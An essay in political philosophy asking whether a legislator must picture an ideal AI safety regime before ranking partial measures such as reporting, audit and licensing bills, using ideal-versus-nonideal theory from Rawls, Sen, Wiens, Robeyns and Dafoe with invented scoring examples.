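# Do we need a picture of the ideal AI safety regime to rank partial AI regulations?

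## The question and the distinctions it depends on

AI safety regulation consists of the laws, licences, audits and agreements through which governments try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes that kill very large numbers of people. Most of the measures that legislatures debate are partial, meaning that they cover some developers or some dangers and leave the rest for later. There is no general agreement on what a complete regime would look like. Political philosophers have long debated a similar problem, which is whether people who want to make a society more just must first work out what a perfectly just society would look like. For AI, the question is whether a legislature can rank partial measures without first describing its ideal regime.

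Suppose a legislator has time to pass only one of three bills. Bill R (for reporting) requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to a public office. Bill A (for audit) requires those developers to let in independent auditors once a year. Bill L (for licence) forbids anyone to start training a model above a certain size without a licence from an agency. Real bills mix these elements, but keeping them separate makes the comparison easier to follow.

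To rank the three, she needs to forecast how many incidents companies would report under R, whether A would have enough competent auditors, and whether L would stop dangerous training runs or drive them abroad. She also needs to know what she values and how much of one good she would give up for another. It is less obvious that she needs a picture of the finished system, meaning the agencies, treaties, liability rules and technical controls that would govern AI best if she could have whatever she wanted.

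### Rawls's distinction and its three readings

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who separated ideal from nonideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the survey *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, Valentini (2012) identifies two assumptions behind ideal theory as Rawls understood it. The first is that all relevant agents comply with the demands of justice that apply to them. The second is that natural and historical conditions are favourable, meaning that the society is developed enough, economically and socially, to realise justice. Nonideal theory drops one or both assumptions. Rawls gave only a few pages to partial compliance. He thought ideal theory had to come first because it provided "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of the more pressing problems of injustice.

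Later writers have used "ideal theory" and "non-ideal theory" to mark at least three different contrasts, and Valentini observes that they often talk at cross purposes as a result.

One distinction, between full and partial compliance, matters a good deal for the three bills. If every developer obeyed every rule, auditors would find each year that companies were following their published safety plans. A would then add little to R, though auditors might still catch honest mistakes. Since R costs less, a legislator who assumed full compliance would probably put R first. If some companies cut corners or leave incidents out of their reports, A can rank above R. Valentini mentions a parallel argument about affirmative action, which might be unjust in a society without racial discrimination and still be the right policy in one with widespread prejudice.

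Partial compliance also raises the question of how much to do when others do nothing. Two of Valentini's examples suggest different answers. A wealthy woman whose rich neighbours give nothing to the poor can help many more people by giving more than her fair share, at little cost to herself, and many would think that she should. A man knows that a protest would free an unjustly sentenced activist if enough people came, but that nobody else will come, and it is hard to see why he must protest alone. A country that considers L while its rivals refuse could be in either position. It is like the wealthy woman if its licensing agency would prevent training runs that nobody would then carry out elsewhere, and closer to the protester if the runs would move abroad. Valentini doubts that any master principle covers all such cases and suggests only that people ought to do what is reasonably within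 their power.

The distinction between utopian and realistic theory concerns how many facts about the world a theorist should build into her principles. At the utopian end, the philosopher G. A. Cohen holds that no facts constrain justice. Rawls allowed some facts in, such as moderate scarcity and limited altruism. His realist critics want to include more, such as political disagreement, existing power, greed and corruption. Valentini argues that principles tend to be ineffective if they ignore how people behave, and tend to excuse bad behavior if they take all of it as given. Suppose justice requires the rich to donate 60% of their income. A theorist who asks for only 1%, to allow for their selfishness, hides most of what they are doing wrong.

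The legislator could make either mistake. If she treats industry resistance as an unalterable fact, she may conclude that R is the most anyone can ask for and overlook how little it protects. If she forgets that her country has only a handful of people able to evaluate a licence application, she will write a version of L that nobody can administer. Valentini is sympathetic to the political theorist Joseph Carens's suggestion that how many facts we should take as given depends on our purpose. On this view, we should assume little when measuring how far society falls short, but a lot when designing a rule that will work next year.

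The last contrast is between end-state and transitional theory. Here ideal theory sets the long-term goal of reform, and nonideal theory covers the steps toward it. Rawls held that without at least an outline of the goal, nonideal theory "lacks an objective". His critics, most famously the economist Amartya Sen, reply that people can identify improvements without knowing what would be best.

For AI regulation, this end-state reading matters most because it concerns whether someone choosing the next step needs to know the end state. Compliance matters almost as much, since the ranking of R and A can depend on it. Feasibility matters as a question of degree, because anyone who ranks bills needs some facts about what governments can carry out. Cohen's fully utopian position matters least, which fits his own view that rules are chosen at a later stage, when justice is considered together with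 other values and the facts.

A detailed plan for the best AI regime in a world where developers cheat would be ideal theory on the end-state reading but nonideal theory on the compliance reading. So we need to define "the ideal" more precisely before we can say whether the legislator needs it.

### Four things that people call "the ideal"

People sometimes use "ideal" to mean a single value, such as safety. The political theorist David Wiens calls this an evaluative criterion, a basic consideration that tells in favour of one option or another. In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again* (2022), he distinguishes it from an evaluative standard, which consists of all the relevant criteria together with their relative importance. A standard can be simple, as when liberty and material well-being count equally. It can also be conditional, as in his example where liberty matters more than well-being when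 well-being is above a certain level, and less when it is below.

A safety threshold is a different kind of thing. It is the level of protection below which a catastrophe is not prevented, and so it depends on how AI systems and their developers behave, whatever anyone happens to value. (The level at which Wiens's example switches its weights is a feature of the evaluator's judgement. The two are easy to confuse because both look like a line on a scale.)

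Finally, the ideal regime is a full specification of the institutions and rules that would govern AI best, usually assuming that everyone complies. In Wiens's model, a theorist picks as her ideal the scenario that ranks highest by her evaluative standard among those that fit her favourable assumptions. Because she uses the standard to pick the ideal, she doesn't need the ideal in order to have the standard.

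An example with invented numbers shows how far the legislator can get without an ideal regime. Suppose she scores each bill from 0 to 10 on both its protection against catastrophe and the burden it places on developers and the public. Her overall score is *w* × protection − burden, where *w* is how many points of burden she would accept for one more point of protection.

| Bill | Protection | Burden | Score if *w* = 2 | Score if *w* = 3 |
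|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| L | 6 | 7 | 5 | 11 |

At a weight of 2 she ranks A first, then L, then R. At a weight of 3 she ranks L first, then A, then R. A and L tie at 2.5. If she cannot decide where between 2 and 3 her weight lies, she still has a partial ranking that puts R last. That would be enough to vote against R, but not to choose between A and L.

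The calculation doesn't describe an ideal regime, and the legislator may have no idea whether the best possible system would include licences. Two of her colleagues could accept every number in the table and a weight of 2, and so agree on the ranking A, L, R, even if one's ideal is an international agency that approves every large training run and the other's is a system that relies mostly on courts and insurers. A defender of ideal theory can fairly ask where the weight came from, and may suspect that the legislator chose it with some picture of a good regime in mind. Perhaps she did. But the defender would then have to show how that picture determines the weight, since her colleagues accept the same weight despite having very different pictures.

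The safety threshold makes trouble of another sort. Suppose that only a protection score of 8 prevents the catastrophe. All three bills fall short, and the scores of 2, 4 and 6 may give her a false sense of progress. Even so, knowing that the line lies at 8 is much less than knowing an ideal regime. Several quite different sets of institutions might reach 8, and she could be sure of the number without being able to describe one of them. (In practice she would be lucky to know the number.)

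Keeping the standard separate from the regime also guards against circular argument. Wiens imagines someone who uses Rawls's two principles of justice both as the candidate ideal and as the test of candidates, so the principles are bound to pass. Similarly, an advocate of licensing who judges every proposal by how much licensing it contains will conclude that the ideal regime is a licensing regime, but this gives people who doubted that conclusion no reason to accept it.

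### Benchmark or target, necessary or merely helpful

In a 2025 survey in *Philosophy Compass*, Wiens recommends analysing each issue in the debates over ideal theory separately. For someone choosing among bills, the most useful distinction is between two roles that an ideal regime might play, which correspond to two views Wiens (2014) names in *Against Ideal Guidance*. On the target view, political ideals specify principles that people should aim to satisfy, even if only approximately. On the benchmark view, ideals specify a standard by which people rank their options.

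His later paper makes the definitions stricter. For the benchmark view, Wiens counts an ideal theory as informative if its content gives non-redundant information to someone specifying the principles for ranking feasible improvements on the status quo when circumstances fall short of the theorist's favourable assumptions. For the target view, the content has to give non-redundant information about the principles that characterise an appropriate long-term objective for political action. The most important requirement in both definitions is that the information be non-redundant, so an ideal that merely agrees with what the legislator had already worked out by other means does not count.

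These definitions concern general principles, which many institutional arrangements could satisfy. An ideal AI regime is more concrete, because it includes specific agencies and rules. That makes it harder to specify but, if specified, easier to compare with a bill. The definitions apply easily to AI regimes, but the arguments philosophers have built on them may not, so each argument needs to be checked separately.

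The two jobs can lead the legislator to choose different bills. If she uses the ideal regime as a benchmark, she asks which bill would be best to live under, and may choose A. If she uses it as a target, she asks which bill leads towards it, and may prefer R because the reporting office could grow into the licensing agency she eventually wants. She can also accept one view and reject the other. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, therefore treats benchmark and target as separate questions.

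The problem-solving view is opposed to both. On this view, reformers start from failures they can identify and compare feasible remedies. *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory* (Wiens 2011) presents an early version, "institutional failure analysis", as a replacement for guidance by ideal principles. A legislator who followed it would start with a problem such as companies concealing incidents, ask why they do so, and judge R, A and L by how well each deals with the cause.

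Each view also has a strong version, that nobody can rank partial measures without an ideal regime, and a weak version, that an ideal regime helps. One sound ranking made without an ideal refutes the strong claim. Ranking A above R in the table looks like such a case, provided the weights were not covertly derived from an ideal. Such examples do not refute the weak claim. Wiens compares an ideal to a travel guide. Nobody needs one to enjoy a trip to Argentina, and owning one does not guarantee enjoyment, but it can still be useful unless it is misleading or uninformative. Critics who want to reject the weak claim therefore have to show that ideals mislead or add nothing. Wiens tries to show that they add nothing by arguing that they are redundant, but he limits this conclusion to ranking and target-setting. He allows that ideals may have other uses, such as clarifying the concepts that go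 into a standard.

The disagreement is about whether a description of the ideal regime would help the legislator if she already has a standard and decent forecasts. To be worth the effort, the description has to change her ranking of the bills, or at least settle the open pair of A and L. Suppose that L shares more features with the ideal regime than A does. That favours L only if a regime with more of the ideal's features is safer than one with fewer, which may be false when the features work only in combination. A legislature that always takes the next improvement might move from R to A and get stuck there because no small change improves on A, although a much better regime exists that would require larger changes. Passing R might help provide the trained staff and public support that L needs, or it might let opponents of L claim that the legislature has dealt with the matter. If only a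 complete regime prevents the catastrophe, R, A and L may all do nothing to prevent it, and the ranking in the table above would then reflect only their side effects.

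## The case for specifying the ideal first

Rawls's claim that ideal theory comes first is one of the most ambitious made for ideals. He judged existing institutions by an ideal conception of justice, and held them to be unjust "to the extent that they depart from it without sufficient reason". On this view, a reformer without an ideal has no standard for judging real institutions. Rawls thought ideal theory was worth studying only if it was "the fundamental part of the theory of justice" and essential to the nonideal part.

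On this view, the legislator choosing between bills on reporting (R), audits (A) and licences (L) should first work out the principles that would govern AI under an ideal regime. She should then ask how far each bill would leave her country from meeting them.

Hardly anyone now defends Rawls's claim in full. Barrett (2020) writes in *Social Reform in a Complex World* that the view that nobody can address urgent injustices without a conception of the ideal has met so much criticism that it is "all but abandoned". Barrett is a critic of ideal theory, but its defenders concede that people can recognise the plainest injustices without it. He allows that ideals might help people to see how existing arrangements fall short, or to uncover the criteria by which they judge them, and that ideals might be worth knowing for their own sake. Other philosophers go further and hold that ideals become necessary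 when a comparison is difficult, or when today's choice limits later ones. The choice between A and L is difficult in this way, so the retreat from Rawls's claim doesn't settle whether the legislator needs an ideal.

### Hard comparisons need principles

Sen argued that an account of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing one society with another. Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, partly agrees. Nobody needs such an account to see that a society whose police arrest people arbitrarily is worse than an otherwise identical society whose police do not. But she argues that this comparison requires no other theory either, so Sen's examples would count against theories of justice in general.

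Theory becomes useful when intuitions are shaky or clash. Valentini asks whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some citizens is more or less unjust than one that leaves some in destitution, and whether a country with the death penalty is less just than one that has abolished it but suffers far more serious crime. People disagree about such cases, and one person's convictions may conflict. People need general principles to sort out their priorities, and Valentini thinks that making their judgements coherent gradually produces a picture of what justice requires.

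She adds that Rawls's principles, although they describe a fully just society, already allow some comparisons. Basic liberties take strict priority over fair equality of opportunity, which takes strict priority over the difference principle, the rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off. A society that violates basic liberties is therefore more unjust than one that respects them, however unequal incomes are in the second. The principles do not specify how to weigh one basic liberty against another, but Valentini treats this as unfinished work rather than a reason to give up the method.

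A strict order would help the legislator too. If she became convinced that protection takes strict priority over burden, she would rank L first, then A, then R, and her uncertainty about how much burden to accept would no longer matter. But "protection first" is a rule for judging regimes, and it leaves open whether the best one has a licensing agency at all. Valentini similarly argues that Rawls's principles do not pick out one perfect set of institutions, since different societies may need different arrangements to satisfy them. Valentini's reply to Sen therefore shows that the legislator needs an evaluative standard for hard cases, but not that she needs an ideal regime.

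Valentini has a further argument, about perfect justice. For a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, things can always get better. On other conceptions, justice has a cut-off point beyond which it makes no sense to speak of more justice. If it does, people have a practical interest in knowing where that point lies, so that they can decide whether to keep reforming or to preserve what they have. A legislature that had passed R, A and L might want to know whether it could stop. But it could state the stopping point without describing any institutions, as with the safety threshold, for instance as a maximum acceptable yearly risk of catastrophe.

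### Ideals as a way to find out what matters

So far the legislator has judged bills on two criteria, protection and burden, but she may have missed one. Adam Swift's *The Value of Philosophy in Nonideal Circumstances* (2008) is the best-known defence of the idea that ideals can help her find it. Swift argues that ideals reveal which values are at stake in a choice and how much each weighs against the others. Jubb (2016), in *Norms, Evaluations, and Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, describes Swift's paper as mainly a vindication of ideal theory against Sen. Gilabert (2012), in *Comparative Assessments of Justice, Political Feasibility, and Ideal Theory*, also resists Sen's sharp contrast between studying perfect justice and comparing feasible reforms. He wants philosophers to keep pursuing ambitious theories, including theories of perfect justice, while thinking carefully about whether anyone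 could carry them out. Barrett cites Swift and Gilabert when he allows that ideal theory may uncover our basic evaluative criteria.

For example, the legislator might imagine a world in which one excellent agency decides who may build advanced AI, every developer obeys, and no accidents happen. Protection is complete and the burden is light, but she dislikes the arrangement because so few people hold so much power. She has discovered a third criterion, concentration of power, which also applies to the bills in front of her. Suppose she gives R, A and L penalties of 0, 1 and 4 on this criterion and subtracts these from their earlier scores.

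| Bill | Earlier score, *w* = 2 | New score, *w* = 2 | Earlier score, *w* = 3 | New score, *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 6 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| L | 5 | 1 | 11 | 7 |

A now ranks first at both weights and at every weight between them, so imagining the ideal lets her rank a pair she could not rank before. I think this is the most promising way for an ideal to be useful.

However, the legislator learned from disliking the agency, so she did not need to believe it was ideal. A story about an AI dictatorship, or the history of a regulator that became too powerful, could have taught her the same lesson.

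### Robeyns's navigation map

Robeyns (2010), in *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?*, agrees with Sen that a theory of perfect justice is not enough to guide reform, but argues that reformers still need one. "Transcendental" is Sen's word for theories that describe a perfectly just situation. Everyone can see that training child soldiers is unjust, but they may not all see subtler injustices.

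Robeyns's example is a liberal society in which, after decades of feminist activism, many citizens believe that men and women already enjoy full justice. She argues that to contest this belief, one has to state the conditions that a gender-just society would meet and then show that this society fails them. Robeyns posted an earlier version on the academic blog Crooked Timber as *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), and one reader replied that anyone can dismiss a claim of perfect justice by asking whether it concerns the real world. That reply seems too quick, because people who call a problem solved usually mean that nothing remains that would justify a new law, and a critic has to point to something that does.

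If a minister announces that existing law already makes AI safe enough, an opponent could answer that adequate AI regulation must cover every developer of dangerous models, have someone outside the company check its claims, and give someone the power to stop a training run. These conditions are more specific than "safety matters" but much less specific than a plan of the best regime.

The blog version also compares two welfare states. One has more working poor, with little security and low taxes on earnings. The other has a decent minimum wage and generous benefits, but more people in long-term unemployment. Which is more just depends partly on whether it is worse to be poor or to be trapped without work, and Robeyns observes that people who argue about this appeal to principles such as equality of opportunity. In the discussion below the post, the philosopher Chris Bertram predicted that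 political philosophers who turned to policy studies would soon have to return to abstract questions, because people would ask them to justify the values in their policies. Both points support the need for principles, but neither requires a picture of the best welfare state.

Robeyns's other main argument is that reformers need a complete "navigation map" from where they are to where they want to be, because an early choice can close off later ones. Suppose a society scores 50 on a scale where 100 means fully just. One reform would raise it to 70 and another only to 55, so someone who compares only the next steps would pick the first. But after the first reform the society could later reach at most 80, while after the second it could reach at most 95. The philosopher A. John Simmons makes a similar point about transitions.

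The example shows that short-term comparisons can mislead, but it is less clear that it shows a need for the ideal. The reformer chooses the second path because 95 is more than 80, and she would choose it even if she had no idea what a society at 100 looked like. She needs a scale for scoring societies and a forecast of where each path leads. Robeyns could answer that nobody can trace every path, and that reformers can use a final goal to choose which ones to explore. But a goal that is fairly good rather than ideal might serve that purpose just as well.

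Robeyns also asks for less than the word "complete" suggests. Her argument does not require people to agree on the ideal, and she accepts that its principles may be plural and vague, and that the public may need to weigh them through debate. She writes that even an incomplete account provides "a set of standards or ideals" for judging possible paths. These concessions bring her ideal close to an evaluative standard. She also shares Sen's practical complaint that academic philosophers give perfect justice too much attention and status, and would like them to spend more time on reforms.

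Jubb defends ideal theory on different grounds. By ideal theory he means a more or less complete specification of the rights, duties and powers in a perfected society, which is close to a picture of an ideal regime. But he distinguishes evaluations, which rank states of affairs, from norms, which are requirements on how agents act. He argues that the point of ideal theory is to describe relations that people govern appropriately, and that someone who only wants a ranking will tend to miss this point. He also warns that ranking the alternatives may be just as hard as working out how to act rightly in a wrongful world.

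Suppose L lets the head of the licensing agency refuse an application without giving reasons. A legislator might think this wrong even if every refusal made the world safer, because officials owe applicants an explanation. She could use that norm to reject or amend L before ranking any bills. An ideal of legitimate government may help her find such norms, but on Jubb's own account its main purpose is not to rank the remaining bills.

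### AI ideal governance

The phrase "AI ideal governance" comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, whose research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the field into three areas. The technical landscape covers what AI could do, and AI politics covers how firms, governments and publics compete over it. Under AI ideal governance, Dafoe asks, "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what might we cooperate to build?" This third area covers the values that different groups share, the institutions that could serve those values, and simple, appealing visions that might persuade rivals to work together.

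Dafoe wants institutions that can resist both capture by a would-be dictator and tyranny by a majority, and that give powerful parties reasons to keep participating. This is ideal theory about the end state, but without the assumption of full compliance.

Dafoe argues that people steer events better when they have said what they are trying to achieve, and that a shared vision helps them coordinate. A sufficiently attractive and realistic model could even lead rivals out of a race, and the remaining problem would then be what steps to take to get there. He also argues for starting early, because countries and companies may agree to share the wealth from AI while the stakes are low and nobody knows who will become rich, but may refuse once they know who has won. In slides from the following year, Dafoe (2019) lists ideal governance separately from policy, which he describes as translating long-term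 goals into near-term actions.

In most of these reasons, the ideal serves as a target or a source of motivation. Only the argument for starting early bears directly on a choice among today's bills. It suggests, for example, that the legislator should care whether R gives the reporting office an independent board, since one may be easy to get now and hard to add later. She can see this without knowing what the rest of the system will look like, as long as she knows that independence will matter.

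Some people object that AI ideal governance is dangerous because a blueprint for the future may leave no room for people who want different lives. The philosopher Robert Nozick listed many people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and asked whether one kind of life was best for all of them. A defender can reply that a plan for a laboratory's constitution or a licensing agency need not prescribe how anyone lives, and that some utopias have freedom as their whole purpose. When the writer Holden Karnofsky polled people on several imagined utopias, one modelled on Nozick's ideas did much better than less liberal alternatives.

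An older fear, which Karl Popper expressed in the last century, is that people will excuse violence in pursuit of an intoxicating goal. Defenders of ideals reply that people can treat an ideal as provisional, revise it when they think of something better, and use it much as philosophers use thought experiments. This shows that ideals need not be dangerous, but it is less reassuring about governments because they find it harder than philosophers to revise their goals.

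A second worry is that ideals discourage people. People may lament how far they are from a perfect future instead of acting, they may find that future too strange to be appealing, and fear of catastrophe may motivate them more reliably than hope. Defenders answer that an ideal can come with a plan for reaching it and that different people respond to different things. They cite Al Gore's speech about a planetary information network and the technology founders whom science fiction inspired. They largely concede the problem of strangeness, which is serious because any detailed picture of life after very advanced AI may seem as odd to us as a secular democracy would have seemed to a medieval courtier. The evidence on motivation is mostly anecdotal, and even an inspiring picture may be useless for ranking bills.

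Choosing a different picture of the ideal can change which policy someone supports. This is one reply to the objection that matters most to the legislator, that ideals do not help anyone to act. For example, a 2021 World Economic Forum report described six possible economic futures with AI. Someone who hopes that machines will take over only the dull tasks has reason to support AI that works alongside people, while someone who hopes that machines will do all the work has more reason to support a universal basic income.

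Critics respond that the course of AI is too uncertain for such plans. Defenders suggest choosing goals that people could reach by several routes, and add that planning is useful even if the plan fails. For instance, a society that planned to automate all work might find that it can't, but still learn that it values leisure and look for ways to share it more equally. This is a good reply, and it also shows that little of the ideal has to survive beyond a better understanding of what people value.

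### What a specification would have to contain

A full specification of an AI regime would be long. Dafoe mentions its constitutional foundation, who may make which decisions and under what conditions, the voting rules, and who must pass what information to whom. It would also have to cover how the regime keeps the world safe from AI systems that do not share human values. This might require central control of AI development, or wide surveillance of AI projects with the power to shut them down quickly. Dafoe thinks several cooperating powers might be able to do this without concentrating power so heavily, but he does not claim to know. Either way, the regime would need protections against its own abuse of power, and Dafoe lists familiar ones such as elections, independent courts, federalism and constitutional rights.

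Dafoe's agenda sketches four possible international bodies, each stronger than the last, but it contains no finished blueprint, and he calls ideal governance its least developed part. The weakest body would set safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. Dafoe considers this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A body modelled on the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency would also verify compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions on violators. A stronger one would have the means to enforce the rules itself. The strongest would take over the dangerous work, running a global AI development programme with a monopoly on the technology and enough independence from the great powers. Dafoe calls this the "Atomic Development Authority" model, after the body that American officials unsuccessfully proposed in 1946 to control nuclear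 materials.

Even the strongest model leaves most of the details unspecified. Dafoe asks whether great powers would ever give up so much authority, how to ensure that the body is competent and well motivated, and how to keep it from becoming totalitarian. A drafter would also have to decide which AI work counts as dangerous, who appoints the directors, and what happens to countries that stay outside.

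The sketch gives the legislator little help with her three bills. If she favours the verification model, she may like A because it trains inspectors. If she favours a global monopoly, she may see L as temporary, since private companies would eventually have no dangerous training runs to license. Either way, she still has to work out what the bill would do in the meantime.

### Would a legislator without an ideal take any rule for progress?

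One reason to specify an ideal is especially strong for AI, where regulators cannot safely learn from repeated disasters. An aviation regulator can count crashes to find out whether a new rule has worked, but an AI regulator cannot wait for several catastrophes that kill millions of people before adjusting the rules. Without that feedback, legislators may measure progress by the number of laws passed and be satisfied with a statute that leaves the main danger untouched. A picture of the whole system might show them how much is missing.

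False progress is a real danger, but whether avoiding it requires a picture of the ideal regime depends on the mistake. Suppose someone proposes a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines. It may be a good law, because people dislike being deceived, but it would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The legislator can see this from her standard and a rough forecast, so she would give the law a protection score near zero whatever she believed about the best agencies or treaties.

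R is a harder case. She might overrate it because she imagines that someone will act on the reports, when the bill gives nobody the power to halt a training run. To catch that mistake, she needs both a standard and an account of how a catastrophe would unfold and what would prevent it: someone notices the danger and tells a person with authority in time, and that person can stop the work. This account is a picture of the whole in the sense that it covers every step from warning to response. But an agency, a court or an international body could supply the power to stop the work, and she can't tell from the account which would be best.

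*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) identifies distinctive features of a world with superintelligent AI and derives from them considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term policy, including AI safety, benefits for everyone, continuity, speed and adaptability. A legislator could use this list to notice that a rule for chatbots does little for safety, or that a rigid version of L will be out of date within a year. The list is derived from the circumstances that policy will face, so it doesn't require designing the best institutions first.

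Such a list does not give her exact weights. Dafoe sees a tension between security and autonomy. Two legislators who accept every item could still disagree about L because one cares more about freedom from central control. Drafting a complete regime might help them discover where they differ, because they would have to decide how much surveillance a shutdown power requires and which court should supervise it. But they could have the same argument over a detailed plan that both considered second-rate.

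Specifying an ideal regime may even encourage the error it was meant to prevent. If the legislator's ideal contains a reporting office, she can count R's passage as progress even though the office has nobody to report to. To catch the mistake, she has to ask what the office would do in her country next year with the powers the bill gives it.

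## The case for comparing proposals without an ideal

A legislator who asks what a reporting office would do next year is comparing feasible options, which she can do without an ideal. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) argues that people should reason about justice in general this way. He compares two versions of the United States. One is the country at the time of the lecture, when more than 40 million people had no medical insurance. In the other, everyone has insurance and all the other problems remain. Neither is perfectly just, so a theory that only separates just societies from unjust ones classes both as unjust, even though they clearly differ in how just they are.

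A defender can answer that an ideal allows finer judgements, because people can measure how far each society is from it. Sen replies that this cannot work, since a society can depart from a just one by restricting any of many liberties or by distributing goods unfairly. Someone has to decide how much each departure matters, and a description of the just society doesn't contain that information.

Suppose everyone agrees that the ideal AI regime has both independent auditors and an agency that can halt a training run. One country has only the auditors and another has only the agency, so each lacks one part of the ideal. To find out which country is better protected, people have to forecast what auditors can achieve without such an agency, and what the agency can achieve without independent checks on companies' claims.

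In the 2009 book, Sen adds that someone who likes red wine best may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red. Similarity to the best option is therefore a poor guide to value, a point economists have developed further in the theory of second best.

So far the argument shows only that an ideal is not sufficient for ranking imperfect options. Sen also argues that it isn't necessary. We can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world, and someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without first identifying the perfect picture.

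Making many of these comparisons will not necessarily identify an ideal. Sen points out that they are guaranteed to produce a best option only under certain conditions, for instance if there are finitely many options and the ranking is complete and transitive. (A ranking is transitive if, whenever one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third.) People may never complete their rankings, because they lack information or cannot settle how to weigh very different considerations. They may then have no best option and still know that some options are better than others.

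### When several standards agree

Legislators who disagree about values can still agree about some bills. Boot (2011), in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, explains two ways Sen thinks this can happen. One is dominance, where an option is better on every relevant criterion. The other, which Sen calls intersection, requires only that people rank two options the same way by their own standards, even if they weigh the criteria differently.

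Dominance can't rank the bills on reporting (R), audits (A) and licences (L), because each bill that protects more also imposes a greater burden. Intersection does a little better. Suppose one legislator cares only about protection and burden, and would accept three points of burden for one more point of protection. Her colleague would accept only two, and he subtracts the earlier penalties for concentrating power (0, 1 and 4). Both score passing no bill at 0.

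| Option | Her score | His score |
|---|---|---|
| No bill | 0 | 0 |
| R | 5 | 3 |
| A | 10 | 5 |
| L | 11 | 1 |

Both rank A above R, and both would rather pass any of the bills than none. She ranks L first and he ranks it last of the three, so they disagree about how L compares with the other two. If a committee chair offers them only R or A, they can both vote for A without settling their dispute about power.

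But this agreement is easily broken. Suppose a third legislator applies the same penalty for concentrated power, but would accept only 0.8 points of burden for a point of protection. He gives R a score of 0.6, A a score of 0.2 and L a score of −6.2. He therefore prefers R to A, and the three no longer agree on the order of any two bills. They still agree that both R and A are better than nothing, which is useful if the likely alternative is to pass nothing, but doesn't help them choose between R and A.

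Boot considers cases of agreement unproblematic but asks what Sen would do when people disagree. Voting may not settle the matter. In Boot's example, one party ranks need above utility and utility above liberty. Another puts liberty first, then need, then utility, and a third puts utility first, then liberty, then need. Majorities then prefer need to utility, utility to liberty, and liberty to need, so no option beats both of the others. The three legislators happen to avoid this, since a majority prefers A to each of the other bills. Even so, Boot would say that the vote does not explain why A is the right choice.

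### Height is easy to measure

The mountain example has an obvious weakness, which Bénicourt (2010) points out in *Unlocatable Justice*, a review of Sen's book for *La Vie des idées*. People who compare mountains already know what they are measuring, but people who compare how just societies are also have to choose the standard. One person may judge by liberty and another by collective happiness, and Sen declines to give them a single criterion.

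Boot makes a similar objection, also using mountains. If people rank mountains by how hard they are to climb, K2 may come out above Everest and the Matterhorn above Mont Blanc, even though Everest and Mont Blanc are higher. Rankings of AI safety laws also depend on the criterion. One legislator may want fewer accidents of every kind, while another cares almost entirely about the chance of a catastrophe that kills millions. The first would think a law that prevents a thousand minor accidents but does nothing about the catastrophe is excellent, while the second would think it nearly worthless.

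This objection shows that people need a standard to compare proposals, so it is a good objection to anyone who thinks that comparison needs no theory. But people can have a standard without having a picture of the ideal regime. Once someone has decided whether to rank mountains by height or by difficulty, they can compare the Matterhorn with Mont Blanc without knowing which mountain is the highest or the hardest to climb.

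Boot comes close to saying this himself. He argues that the same ordered criteria determine both which society is perfectly just and which of two imperfect societies is more just, and he concludes that Sen was wrong to call the two judgements analytically separate. He is right that they have a common source. But he also writes that comparative justice is not deduced from perfect justice, and that both are determined by the theory that supplies the criteria. If so, a legislator who has the criteria can compare proposals without first working out the ideal. Boot's "theory of perfect justice" is largely what Wiens calls an evaluative standard, and much of Boot's disagreement with Sen is about how complete that standard has to be.

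The objection is stronger against Sen's hope that people will agree on enough comparisons to act. Sen thinks people can agree to abolish famine or slavery while disagreeing about income tax. Bénicourt sees no guarantee that people with different views of justice will agree more about famine than about tax. This seems too pessimistic about famine, but it may be about right for AI regulation, where people disagree even about which dangers are serious. An ideal would not produce agreement, though, since people who weigh safety and liberty differently will probably also disagree about the ideal regime.

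Bénicourt adds that people who agree that something is terrible may still disagree about how to fight it. Every legislator may want to prevent an AI system from helping someone start a pandemic, while half of them doubt that licences would work. This disagreement is about causes, so they can make progress by studying how the harm would happen.

### Starting from a failure

Sen's account covers how to compare options but offers less guidance on finding good ones. The problem-solving view offers a procedure for finding them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson described its main steps in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010). In a passage that Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) quote in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, she writes that nonideal theorists look for the causes of a problem so that they can find a remedy that is both possible and right, and decide "who should be charged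 with correcting it". In this procedure, ideals serve as hypotheses about what would solve the problem, and people should revise them if they don't work.

Wiens developed a similar method in *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory*, drawing on Henry Petroski's account of how engineers learn from things that break. The designer identifies a failure, diagnoses its causes and designs something that avoids them. She then looks for ways the new design might fail, and improves it before anyone relies on it.

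Wiens acknowledges a problem with the comparison to engineering. Everyone knows what a bridge is for and can tell when it has failed, but people disagree about the purpose of most institutions. A defender of ideals could say that reformers therefore need an ideal. Wiens answers that they can identify failures, which he treats as injustices that people could remedy, by comparing the present arrangement with feasible alternatives. He ranks health care in eight countries by life expectancy, with Canada at the top and Nigeria at the bottom. Someone else might rank them by how many people have access to care. Both would then have to give reasons for their rankings that don't depend on their own interests. They might never agree on how much each consideration counts, but they could agree that Nigeria should improve its citizens' health and that the United States should widen access.

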